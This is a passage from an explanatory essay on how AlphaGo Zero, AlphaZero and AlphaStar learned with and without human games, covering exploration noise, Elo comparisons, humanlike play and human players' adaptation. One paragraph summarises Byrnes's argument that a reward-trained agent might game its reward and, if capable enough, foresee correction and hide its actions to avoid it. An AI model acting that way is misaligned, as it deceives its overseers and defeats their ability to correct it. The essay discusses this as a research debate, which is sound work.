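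Suppose the values of the moves stay fixed and each round produces the best policy under a reverse-KL penalty with weight λ. Every round multiplies the probability of move a by exp(V(a)/λ), up to a common factor. After k rounds,

π_k(a) is proportional to π_0(a) · exp(k · V(a)/λ),

where π_0 is the starting policy. This is the same as a single step from π_0 with the penalty weight cut to λ/k. A fixed human reference holds the policy back for as long as training lasts, while a moving one lets many small steps add up to a large one.

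In the earlier example, moves A, B and C had values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. People played C, the best move, only 10% of the time. With λ = 1, the probability of playing C grows as follows from three starting policies.

| Rounds | Human start (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Equal start (⅓ each) | Start with C at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
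| 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The equal start, which is roughly what a random network provides, does better here than the human one because people rarely chose the best move in this position. Where people mostly choose well, the human start would be ahead. Either way, the difference disappears after enough rounds, though this takes longer if the start nearly excludes the best move.

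In real training, the values change as the program improves, and the search has to discover them by trying moves. Self-play also has a reputation for cycling, in which a program forgets how to beat its older versions. As a safeguard, DeepMind tested each new network in 400 games against the best one so far and used it to generate training games only if it won more than 55%. Silver and colleagues report smooth progress with no such forgetting. DeepMind later dropped the test for AlphaZero, which still learned, so the test probably wasn't what kept training stable.

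### Exploration without human games

In AlphaGo Fan, the policy trained on human games added variety to the search and to the value network's training positions. AlphaGo Zero relied on randomness for variety in both.

Before each search in a training game, the program mixed noise into the prior for the current position:

P(a) = 0.75 · p(a) + 0.25 · η(a).

Here η is a set of random probabilities drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random numbers that add up to one. DeepMind set the distribution's parameter to 0.03, which is low enough that most of the noise in each draw falls on a few moves, or about eight when there are 250 legal moves.

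A move that receives an eighth of the noise gets a prior of about 0.03, even if the network had given it 1 in 10,000. If all moves look equally good, the search first tries it after about 30 simulations instead of 10,000. Without the noise, a training search of 1,600 simulations would usually not try the move, so the network could never learn that it was good. If the move turns out to be bad, the search stops visiting it, so the noise wastes few simulations.

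The program also sampled its first 30 moves in proportion to their visits, so it played a move with 20% of the visits about 20% of the time. After that it always played the most visited move. The sampling made the openings and the positions that followed vary from game to game. Neither method uses the knowledge, found in human games, of which unusual moves are worth trying. DeepMind made up for this with a very large number of self-play games.

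### The results

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours, it was stronger in test games at 0.4 seconds a move than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, DeepMind matched it against the exact version of AlphaGo Lee that had beaten Lee Sedol, with the same two-hour time limits. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0. It ran on a single machine with four of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips built for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs.

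DeepMind then trained a network twice as deep for 40 days, using 29 million games. A tournament at five seconds a move gave these ratings.

| Version | Start of training | Inputs and rollouts | What learned from the program's own searched games | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games | Handcrafted inputs, rollouts | Nothing | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | Handcrafted inputs, rollouts | Value network | 3,739 |
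| AlphaGo Master | Human games | Handcrafted inputs, rollouts | Policy and value | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Random weights | Stones only, no rollouts | Policy and value | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero's 327-point Elo lead over AlphaGo Master implies that it should win about 87% of their games. In a separate match of 100 games with two-hour limits, it won 89.

DeepMind also tested AlphaGo Zero's network without search, having it always play its most probable move. Its rating was 3,055, close enough to AlphaGo Fan's that it should win more than a third of their games, even though AlphaGo Fan was searching with 176 graphics processors. Search added 2,130 points to AlphaGo Zero's rating. The gap was still large after 40 days of training the network to copy the search, so the network could still improve by copying it.

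### What the comparisons isolate

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is weak evidence about the effect of dropping human games, because the two programs differed in almost everything. AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Master, which started from human games as AlphaGo Lee did, was already 1,119 points above it, so about three-quarters of the improvement came while DeepMind was still using human data.

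Much of that part may come from the network's design. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same 2 million self-play games and gave each AlphaGo Zero's search. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's older design with a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, raised the rating by over 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks into one added around another 600. These ratings come from a different tournament, so they can't simply be subtracted from the gap, but together the two gains are about as large as the whole difference between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master.

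AlphaGo Master is a better comparison for AlphaGo Zero, but they still differ in their starting weights, inputs and rollouts. The rollouts could easily have mattered. They helped AlphaGo Fan, whose value network was weak, but fast, careless playouts may have made evaluations worse when combined with a much better value network. Silver and colleagues don't give the size of AlphaGo Master's network or report a version that changes only the starting weights. The 327-point gap therefore combines the effects of at least three changes. The human start might explain all of it or none of it, or might even have helped Master slightly, with the other changes outweighing that gain.

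In the most controlled experiment, DeepMind compared the 20-block network from the three-day run with one of the same architecture trained on the KGS games that AlphaGo Fan had learned from. Both used the same search. The human-trained player was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training. The human-trained network remained better at predicting people's moves, but AlphaGo Zero's network predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

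Self-play beat a capable human-trained network. That network predicted 60.4% of moves in held-out KGS games, more than any earlier network, and largely avoided the memorising that had spoiled AlphaGo Fan's first value network. DeepMind trained one network to predict both moves and winners, with a weight of only 0.01 on the value error, and the error on new games fell to 0.185, half the earlier 0.37. Human games were therefore a better source for a value function than the 2016 results had suggested.

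But this experiment compares human games alone with self-play alone. Unlike AlphaGo Master, the human-trained network did not go on to train through self-play. AlphaGo Zero's first run also produced far more data, nearly a billion positions at about 200 per game, compared with about 30 million in the KGS collection.

The learning curve shows roughly how much training time a human start could have saved. AlphaGo Zero reached the level of the human-trained player in less than a day, so starting at that level would have saved less than a day, unless the human start also had a lasting effect on what the program learned. That saving is less than a third of the three-day run and less than 2.5% of the 40-day run.

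### Testing DeepMind's reasons

Silver and colleagues argue that expert data is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and that it may limit performance even when it is reliable. Go is a poor example of expensive data, because people had already played the KGS games and DeepMind only had to collect them. Large collections of human games also exist for chess and shogi, so availability was not a problem either. For these games, self-play replaced easily obtained data with a large amount of computation. The self-play games in the three-day Go run took about 12 years of thinking time, at 0.4 seconds for each of roughly 200 moves per game, and DeepMind could fit that into three days only by running many games at once. The arguments about cost and availability are stronger for problems that no person has worked on, or where collecting demonstrations is slow.

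Whether human games limit a program's strength depends on how the program uses them. A network that only imitates people is unlikely to become much better than them, and AlphaGo Zero's quick victory over the human-trained player is consistent with this. If a program only starts from human games, later training can move it away from human play. AlphaGo Master started that way and lost none of its 60 games against the best players in the world. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, nevertheless attribute the new method's power to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". They also say that the change of algorithm mattered most, but AlphaGo Master used that algorithm too.

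Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reports that an outside observer, the computer scientist Satinder Singh, drew the similarly broad conclusion that programs based on reinforcement learning can far outperform those that rely on human expertise. This is a fair reading of the match with AlphaGo Lee. But AlphaGo Master used both reinforcement learning and human expertise, and it was much closer in strength to AlphaGo Zero than to AlphaGo Lee.

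Silver has also given a reason for dropping human games that doesn't depend on playing strength. Physics World quotes him telling an audience in Heidelberg that supplying existing human knowledge leaves open AI's deepest question, "how it can learn for itself to solve problems". Even if human games make a program stronger, a program that starts from them can't show that it could have discovered the knowledge in its play without people.

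The remaining reason for dropping human games was generality. Human records, handcrafted inputs and rollout patterns are specific to one game, so a programmer has to replace them to adapt the program to another. DeepMind tested whether its method generalized by applying nearly the same program to chess and shogi.

### AlphaZero: the same method in three games

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero two months after AlphaGo Zero. The final version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), reported longer matches under stricter conditions.

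For AlphaZero, DeepMind removed several features that suited only Go. AlphaGo Zero had rotated and reflected each position to get eight training examples out of one. AlphaZero did not, because this is wrong in chess, where pawns move only forward. It also predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess and shogi games can be drawn. It updated one network continuously. All three games used the same settings except for the learning-rate schedule and the exploration noise. The noise parameter was 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, since a game with fewer legal moves needs the noise spread more evenly among them.

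AlphaZero's opponents were the champion chess program Stockfish, the champion shogi program Elmo, and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move.

| Game | Length of training | Time to pass a reference program | Result of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws against Stockfish |
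| Shogi | 12 hours | 2 hours (Elmo) | Won 91.2% against Elmo |
| Go | 13 days | 30 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | Won 61% against AlphaGo Zero |

The first version of the chess result came from only 100 games at one minute per move, and AlphaZero lost none of them. For the final version, DeepMind also tested AlphaZero against a newer Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book, which is a set of prepared opening moves. AlphaZero won those matches by large margins, and it also beat Stockfish when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Separate training runs reached similar strength, so the results did not depend on one lucky run. In Go, AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, but DeepMind reports no match against the stronger 40-day version.

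Stockfish relied on a different kind of human knowledge from AlphaGo. Strong players and programmers had designed the features it used to judge a position, such as king safety and pawn structure, and had tuned the weight of each. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that this approach had worked well in chess and shogi, but nobody had found good enough rules for judging Go positions, so Go programs had to learn from game records or self-play. The match with Stockfish therefore shows that self-play could replace handcrafted chess knowledge. It doesn't compare learning with and without human games, and DeepMind didn't publish a chess version of AlphaGo Master that would allow that comparison.

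AlphaZero's learned policy made up for a much slower search. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, so it had to be far more selective about which lines it followed. AlphaGo had needed human games to learn this selectivity, but AlphaZero learned it from self-play alone in chess, shogi and Go. *Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that one method can be both general and strong. Of the arguments for dropping human games, the argument from generality has the best experimental support.

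### What the rules and the simulator supplied

AlphaZero used no human games, but it had a perfect simulator. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they gave it. The simulator computed the exact position after each move, when a game was over and who had won. The inputs and outputs matched the shape of the board and the ways the pieces move, and the noise setting depended on the typical number of legal moves. Chess and shogi games that exceeded a maximum length counted as draws.

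The method depends on the rules at every step. The search improves on the network because it can simulate the true consequences of a move thousands of times without playing the move in the real game. An inaccurate simulator would train the network on wrong results. The simulator also has to be fast, because AlphaGo Zero's three-day run involved about 4.9 million games, with 200 moves per game and 1,600 simulations per move, or roughly 1.6 trillion simulations. For AlphaZero, DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games and 16 to train the network.

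The rules also provide an exact reward. A win in Go counts the same however strange the moves were, so a program can depart completely from human play without pursuing the wrong goal. Neither player has hidden information, so the search can start from the true position and look for one strong move without accounting for what that move reveals.

Silver and colleagues describe the approach as most directly applicable to games where one player's gain is the other's loss and both players see everything. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) suggest in *AlphaZero* that it might master any game of perfect information. StarCraft hides much of the map and offers vastly more actions, and DeepMind went back to using human games for it.

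### The argument beyond games

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) extend the case against human data to AI in general. They argue that systems trained on human text can become competent at many tasks, but that imitation alone is unlikely to make them superhuman in many important fields. High-quality human data is running out, and it cannot contain theorems or inventions that nobody has thought of. Training on people's judgments has a similar limit, because a system gets no reward for a good idea that the person rating it fails to appreciate. In one of their examples, an AI trained on human reasoning from 1,000 years ago might have explained physics in theistic terms, and would have needed experiments to get any further.

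They want future agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, with rewards taken from measurements such as exam results or the strength of a material. Ineffable Intelligence, a company Silver leads, is pursuing a strict form of this. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital, describes the company's approach as reinforcement learning with no pre-training and no human data.

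The essay's evidence supports a weaker claim. Its main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning, so its training resembled AlphaGo Master's more than AlphaGo Zero's. It also had a formal proof checker, which determines whether a proof is correct as exactly as the rules of Go determine who won. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier programs that learned in simulators never moved from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones, and that human data reduced language models' need for exploration. AlphaGo Zero could make up for the lack of human data with noise and millions of games, but an agent that has to wait for real exams or experiments can't try nearly as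 many things.

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts that such agents could become superhuman but objects that they would not inherit ordinary human tendencies such as kindness and respect for norms. A language model inherits many of these tendencies because it learns to write what people would write in the same situation. An agent that learns only from rewards may learn a great deal about what people want, but that knowledge gives it no reason to care. Most people care about others for their own sake, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives that nobody yet knows how to write into a reward function. Without these drives, he expects an agent to cooperate only while cooperation serves its goal.

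Silver and Sutton disagree with Byrnes about whether people could correct a bad reward in time. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent told to improve a user's fitness could receive a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps, and that the user's feedback could adjust this reward if it led to bad behavior. Byrnes replies that the agent could strap the step counter to a paint shaker. He agrees that people can fix problems like this today by switching the agent off and changing the reward, but argues that an agent good enough at planning would foresee the correction and work around it, perhaps by hiding what it was doing. Silver and Sutton concede that perfect alignment is not guaranteed and that agents trained without human data may be harder to interpret.

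AlphaGo Zero's success can't settle this disagreement, because the reward in Go is exactly what its designers wanted. Byrnes does identify a benefit that human data can have apart from improving playing strength. When a reward leaves out part of what people want, imitating people may supply some of the missing part, which a program trained only on the reward would lack.

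## How humanlike play changed once the human games were gone

A board-game program that learns without human games may choose different moves than people would, follow different strategies, or play in a way that people find hard to understand.

### Matching human moves

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero's network on a collection of professional games. After three days of self-play, its top-ranked move was the professional's move in 49.0% of positions. The larger network, after 40 days, reached 51.3%. The network trained on KGS games predicted 54.3% of the professionals' moves, compared with 60.4% of moves in the amateur games it was built to imitate. Removing every human game from training therefore lowered the match rate with professionals by only three to five percentage points. These figures cover the networks' top-ranked moves before any search, so the full program may have matched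 professionals more or less often.

A random legal move would match the professional's about 0.4% of the time. AlphaGo Zero had never seen a human game, yet it matched professional moves at a higher rate than Clark and Storkey's 2014 networks, which learned from human games and predicted 41% to 44% of moves in other collections. Much of what professionals play is apparently good Go that a program can find by itself. The network that trained for 40 days also matched professionals more often than the one that trained for three. It was twice as deep, so the extra training may not be the reason, but these figures give no evidence that longer self-play made the program's moves less like those of humans.

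The gap looks larger for KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu built and trained through self-play. Jacob and colleagues, including Wu, tested three KataGo networks on professional games from 2015 and 2016. The smallest matched about 35% of moves and the two larger ones about 43%, while a network trained on 73,000 earlier professional games matched 57.8%. The DeepMind comparison probably understates what human data can do, because its human-trained network learned from amateur games but was tested on professional ones. That doesn't explain why the larger KataGo networks also scored six to eight percentage points below AlphaGo Zero. The test games and network sizes differed, and either could matter.

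*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) compared chess programs on games from Lichess, a free chess site. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, had learned from self-play. The Maia networks adapted Leela's design but learned from human games. The study used nine test sets, each with about 500,000 positions from players in one 100-point rating band. It left out each side's first five moves because players often know those by heart.

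| Test | Human-trained network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|
| Go professionals, Silver and colleagues | 54.3% | 49.0% after 3 days, 51.3% after 40 days |
| Go professionals, Jacob and colleagues | 57.8% | About 43% (KataGo) |
| Chess players rated 1900 to 1999, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg | 52.9% (Maia) | 46.0% (Leela) |

Stockfish matched human moves less often than either, at most 41.1% of the time. Its handcrafted chess knowledge came from people but did not lead to humanlike moves. The strongest Leela network chose the same move as the strongest Maia network in 63% of positions, as a weaker version of itself in 62%, and as Stockfish in only 47%. By this measure, a strong self-play program played more like a model of good amateurs than like another strong engine, although the researchers limited how far ahead Stockfish could search.

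Self-play programs are much worse at resembling people of a particular strength. Each Maia network predicted moves most accurately for players near its own rating band and less accurately for those further away. One mid-strength version of Leela matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. The weakest version listed in the study matched at most 26%. Stopping self-play early produces a weak program, but its mistakes differ from a weak person's. Training a practice opponent with ordinary human faults therefore still requires human games.

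AlphaGo Zero predicted the winners of human games with smaller errors than the human-trained network, although Silver and colleagues write the opposite at one point. Its accuracy is a little surprising, because its value function estimates how a game would end if AlphaGo Zero played both sides. Professionals apparently play well enough for the same positions to favour the same player. The 40-day network was stronger than the three-day one but predicted slightly less accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.180 against 0.177. Its value estimates might have begun to depend on moves people would miss, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence of this.

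### Search with a human prior

In 2016 AlphaGo combined a policy trained on human games with a long search. Whether search makes play more or less human depends on its settings. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that even ten simulations of tree search lowered Maia's accuracy in predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points, and that more simulations made no further difference. Jacob and colleagues used the same Maia networks with 50 simulations and found that search raised accuracy.

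Jacob and colleagues tried several values of c, the constant that weights the search prior, and they too saw accuracy fall when c was low. They also point out that programs differ in how they score moves the search has not yet tried, and that papers often omit this detail. A difference in c or in this scoring could explain the conflict, but neither study tested this.

Their results for Go show how much strength a program can gain before its play becomes less humanlike. Here, "network alone" means the network trained on professional games.

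| Weight on the human prior (c) | Professional moves matched | Games won against the network alone |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 57.8% | – |
| 5 | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 96.4% |

At c = 1, the program won almost 95% of its games and still predicted professionals' moves better than the network alone did. Values of c between 2 and 10 improved both the accuracy of its top choice and the probabilities it gave to the moves people played. In chess, search improved accuracy for players rated 1900 to 1999 by 0.8 points in three-minute games and by 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes per player plus 15 seconds per move. People calculate more when they have more time, and a modest search seems to reproduce some of that calculation. For players rated 1100, search added only 0.2 points.

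AlphaGo's design could therefore have produced a strong player that stayed fairly close to human moves, but its match settings probably did not. The weight λ of the search's implicit KL penalty shrinks as the search runs longer. With 50 simulations, λ is about 0.14 at c = 1 and about 0.07 at c = 0.5. Search stopped helping to predict professionals' moves somewhere between those two values. AlphaGo used a higher c of 5, but its searches were far longer. Its λ would fall to 0.07 after roughly 5,000 visits to a position, which would take only seconds at AlphaGo's speed, and to 0.016 after 100,000.

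This estimate is rough, because the two programs had different networks and AlphaGo's value network had learned from self-play. But it is consistent with move 37, which AlphaGo chose after searching even though the human prior gave it a probability of about 1 in 10,000. A human prior keeps a program's play humanlike only if the search stops before the program's own evaluations outweigh the prior.

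Developers have since brought back human games, alongside self-play, to train networks that model people and so don't need to be the strongest players. In 2024 Wu released an additional KataGo network, trained on human games, that predicts the moves of players of a chosen rank. KataGo's search can combine those predictions with evaluations from the self-play network. In chess, *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate Maia networks with one that takes both players' ratings into account, and it predicted moves better than the older networks for almost every pairing of skill levels.

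### Finding human strategies and leaving some behind

AlphaGo Zero arrived at many human strategies on its own during training. After three hours it captured stones greedily, much as a human beginner does. After 19 hours its games showed the basics of keeping groups alive and of balancing territory against influence over the rest of the board. By 70 hours it was playing complicated games with several battles at once.

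Professional Go players know hundreds of standard corner sequences, called joseki, which usually give both sides a fair result. Silver and colleagues identified five common joseki that AlphaGo Zero had discovered during its three-day run. They also tracked the corner sequences it played most often at each stage. After ten hours it favoured a weak corner move. After 47 hours it favoured an invasion at the 3-3 point, close to the corner, in a form that professionals also play. It later preferred a variation that was new to professionals. The program thus discovered some human strategies before abandoning them, presumably because the alternatives scored higher in its search.

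*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) compares the program's openings with about five centuries of human games. White has 20 possible first moves, and an untrained network gives them all about the same probability. In each of three training runs, the network narrowed these to the equivalent of seven or eight equally likely moves. Human openings instead became more varied over time. In the 135 games from before 1800 in the paper's database, nearly everyone opened by moving the pawn in front of the king two squares, and the variety was equivalent to only 1.3 equally likely moves. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 3.7.

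The two histories therefore changed in opposite directions and became more alike. The comparison somewhat exaggerates AlphaZero's variety, because its training games included deliberate noise that kept some probability on every move. Between about steps 25,000 and 60,000 of a million-step training run, AlphaZero came to favour the two most popular human first moves, and the combined probability it gave the four standard replies to the king's pawn opening rose from 20% to 80%.

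AlphaZero's choices in the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest chess openings, show that a mismatch with human moves can mean very little. On the third move, Black can make the traditional reply, attacking White's bishop with a pawn, or play the Berlin defence, which develops a knight. AlphaZero gave the pawn move a probability of more than 85% in two of four training runs and gave the Berlin defence about 90% in the other two, although McGrath and colleagues see no major theoretical difference between the moves.

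Humans play both replies, but they long thought the Berlin defence slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it at the top level. In the training runs that settled on the Berlin, AlphaZero began to favour it soon after mastering the basics. A KL penalty would have prevented this kind of divergence, because it keeps equally good moves in the proportions in which people play them. Without the penalty, chance events early in training can decide which move self-play favours.

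### Late ladders and blind spots

AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, one of the first things people learn about Go, much later in training than other basic concepts, which surprised Silver and colleagues. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, threatening to capture it at every step. A single stone on the far side can decide whether the group escapes.

The ladder result doesn't show what the loss of human games alone did. Human games might have helped, because they show which ladders experts play out and which they avoid. But AlphaGo Zero had also lost the handcrafted inputs, some of which indicated directly to the original AlphaGo whether a ladder would work. The network's design is another possible cause. Each layer combines information only from neighbouring points, so information about a stone across the board reaches the ladder only after many layers.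 McGrath and colleagues describe the same delay for bishops' long diagonals in AlphaZero's chess network.

Self-play Go programs also have blind spots that remain even when they play at a superhuman level. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that a program they had trained solely to beat KataGo won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version. It drew KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring, which KataGo evaluated as safe until it was too late to save. The attacking program was weak enough overall that amateurs could beat it.

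The weakness against rings may have more to do with the design of the network than with the missing human data, because a network has to combine information from many distant points to recognise a ring. A self-play program learns only from positions that its own play reaches, and human games would add others. However, people seldom build such rings either, so human games would contain few examples of how to handle them. AlphaGo's search relied on a human prior, and it still lost the game in which Lee Sedol played move 78.

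Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked existing programs and showed that self-play can leave serious gaps, but they did not test whether human games would have filled them. That test would require training two programs that differ only in whether they learned from human games, and then searching for attacks on both.

### Whether people can understand the play

A program that shares few moves with people could still be understandable if it represents positions in similar terms. McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts, such as king safety, inside AlphaZero's network. They computed each concept's value in a large number of positions, using Stockfish or a short program of their own. They then tried to predict that value from a weighted sum of a small part of the network's internal activity, and checked the predictions on new positions.

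Many concepts were easy to predict this way. After 64,000 training steps, activity from the tenth block of layers or later explained more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position. The values AlphaZero gave the pieces also settled close to those in beginners' books. It learned to count material first, as human beginners do, and only later gave weight to king safety and to how freely the pieces could move. A second training run developed in much the same way.

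This method can show that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it to choose a move. The researchers could barely predict some concepts, many of them about pawns. They also tested only concepts people already had, so the method could not reveal anything AlphaZero understood that people did not.

Kramnik's assessment of the games is more direct evidence. Before he had seen their measurements, the researchers gave him 100 random games from each of three pairings between early versions of AlphaZero. He easily described how the versions differed. The first had a crude sense of material and lost pieces in complicated exchanges, while later ones judged more accurately which attacks on the king would succeed. His descriptions agreed well with the measurements. But all these versions came from the first eighth of training, and the finished program's choices are harder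 to explain.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, studied those harder choices. They began with positions where AlphaZero's search had clearly preferred one line of play to another. For each, they looked for a direction in the network's internal activity, written as a vector v, that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

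at every step, where z⁺ is the network's activity along the preferred line and z⁻ its activity along the worse one. Among the vectors that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute entries. This tends to set most of the entries to zero, leaving a simple pattern that increases when AlphaZero follows its plan.

The researchers then kept only concepts that were both teachable and new. A concept was teachable if another AI system that lacked it improved after seeing examples, and new if it relied on patterns of activity that occurred in AlphaZero's games but not in grandmasters' games. In one example, most players would use a rook to keep attacking the black king. AlphaZero instead pulled its queen back and slowly moved its pieces to the other side of the board. This took pressure off the king and gave Black time to respond, but it was the only way to keep White's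 advantage.

Four leading grandmasters, among them current and former world champions, tried to solve puzzles built on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers to some of them, and then tried new puzzles. They found AlphaZero's moves more often after the teaching, and their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated the plans. But four people are a small sample, and practice alone might account for some of the improvement. Filtering for teachability had also removed the concepts that were hardest to teach, so the study shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts but doesn't establish how many.

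Schut and colleagues suggest that people come to a position with fixed ideas about which principles apply, whereas AlphaZero combines principles more freely. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the study, adds that people and AlphaZero have different aims. AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions as though both sides would play perfectly, but a person's human opponent may make mistakes, so a person can have good reasons to choose a move that AlphaZero would reject.

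### People moved toward the programs

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* that the quality of professional Go play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of strong programs in 2017. They studied 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, taking the first 60 moves of each game, and used KataGo to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice.

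After 2016, players also began to leave known sequences earlier, and the moves with which they did so improved. The researchers identified these as the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before in their records. Before then, these new moves scored 0.61 points below other moves on the researchers' scale of quality, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterward they scored only 0.09 points below.

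Memorising the programs' moves would explain some of this, but probably not all. Quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and in players' replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations. It rose between moves 21 and 50 too, although almost every game had become unprecedented by move 21. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that supports the view that the programs caused the change. Players in the Korean army's Go team, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

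These players probably learned from KataGo, and their moves were also rated with it, so "better" partly means "closer to what a self-play program would choose". Because KataGo is far stronger than the players, this matters less for whether people play well than for whether humans and programs have become more alike. On that second question, *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a replay of 300 years of human games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Agreement between the program and the players increased over time, and rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became publicly available.

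The change was smaller in the first moves. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) examined 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, focusing on the first two moves. The new programs changed how often players chose each opening only modestly and briefly, much less than the wave of new openings did in the early twentieth century. This is compatible with the findings of Shin and colleagues, because two games can begin with the same two moves and differ soon after. The small change also suggests that self-play had confirmed many of the openings that professionals already used.

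Any figure for how humanlike a program is therefore depends on when the human games were played. AlphaGo Zero's 49% and 51% come from a comparison with professionals who had mostly not yet studied such programs, and the same networks would probably match more of the moves professionals play today. KataGo's human-trained network accounts for this by letting users choose openings from before or after AlphaZero, as well as a player's rank.

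## AlphaStar: human replays, strategy statistics and the KL penalty, 2019

StarCraft II does not allow the lookahead AlphaZero relied on, and a program that starts from random play is unlikely to find a good strategy by chance. DeepMind therefore returned to human games for AlphaStar, and this time used them throughout training.

### Why exploring from scratch was so hard

A game of StarCraft II lasts about ten minutes. Each of AlphaStar's actions specifies how long to wait before looking at the game again, and the wait averages 370 milliseconds. AlphaStar therefore makes well over a thousand decisions per game, each with about 10^26 options.

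In Go, a search starts from the true position. A StarCraft player sees enemy units only when they are near the player's own, so a search would first have to guess what the opponent owns and then predict what both sides will do. Vinyals and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving search out. In *AlphaStar*, a master's thesis by one of the program's lead developers, Choi (2020) adds that StarCraft runs in real time, so players get no set pause to plan.

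AlphaStar did not use search, so it could discover a strategy only by trying it in a game. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that has learned to fight with ground units. Air units might eventually work better, but the policy's first clumsy attempts to use them would lose games, and training would make it less likely to try them again. The benefit would appear only if the policy happened to perform a precise series of actions, over thousands of steps, that both built air units and used them well.

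Choi describes a similar case with the Banshee, an aircraft that can turn invisible. To use Banshees against a poorly defended opponent, a player has to scout the defences, build several structures in order, produce the aircraft, research invisibility, and then switch it on and off at the right moments. Skipping any step leaves the player worse off than not trying the plan, so a program has to discover the whole plan at once.

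Some invented numbers show how much human games can help. Suppose the plan takes ten decisions, and a policy accustomed to ground units makes each one correctly 1% of the time. It would complete the plan once in 10^20 games. In the earlier version that DeepMind announced in January 2019, each agent experienced up to 200 years of play, or about 10 million ten-minute games (*AlphaStar*, 2019). Suppose also that one human player in 20 goes for Banshees and then makes each of the nine remaining decisions correctly 90% of the time. A policy that imitates human players would complete the plan about once in 50 games, frequently enough to learn from.

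AlphaGo Zero could rely on random noise to explore because its search could examine what followed an unusual move. In StarCraft, a program learns almost nothing about a plan that takes ten decisions from random noise in one of them.

StarCraft strategies beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program must be able to counter many of them. AlphaStar would also be playing against people, and Vinyals and colleagues warn that strategies found through self-play may not work against human opponents. A program that has never trained against a common human attack may have no defence against it.

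Imitation had already worked better than reinforcement learning in early experiments. *StarCraft II* (2017), which presented the game as a challenge for reinforcement learning, reported that a policy trained on replays beat every reinforcement-learned agent at BuildMarines, a small exercise in producing soldiers. The reinforcement-learned agents had trained on that exercise with a restricted set of actions, while the imitating policy was playing the full game.

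### The supervised policy

DeepMind trained a separate policy for each of StarCraft's three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg), which have different units and buildings. It trained them on 971,000 replays, which are game recordings that let a program recover what a player saw and did. The players all had matchmaking ratings (MMR) above 3,500, which put them in the top 22%.

No network could list 10^26 actions and give each a probability. AlphaStar instead chooses an action in parts, such as what to do, when to act next, which units to use and where to send them. Each choice depends on the earlier ones, so the probability of the whole action is a product:

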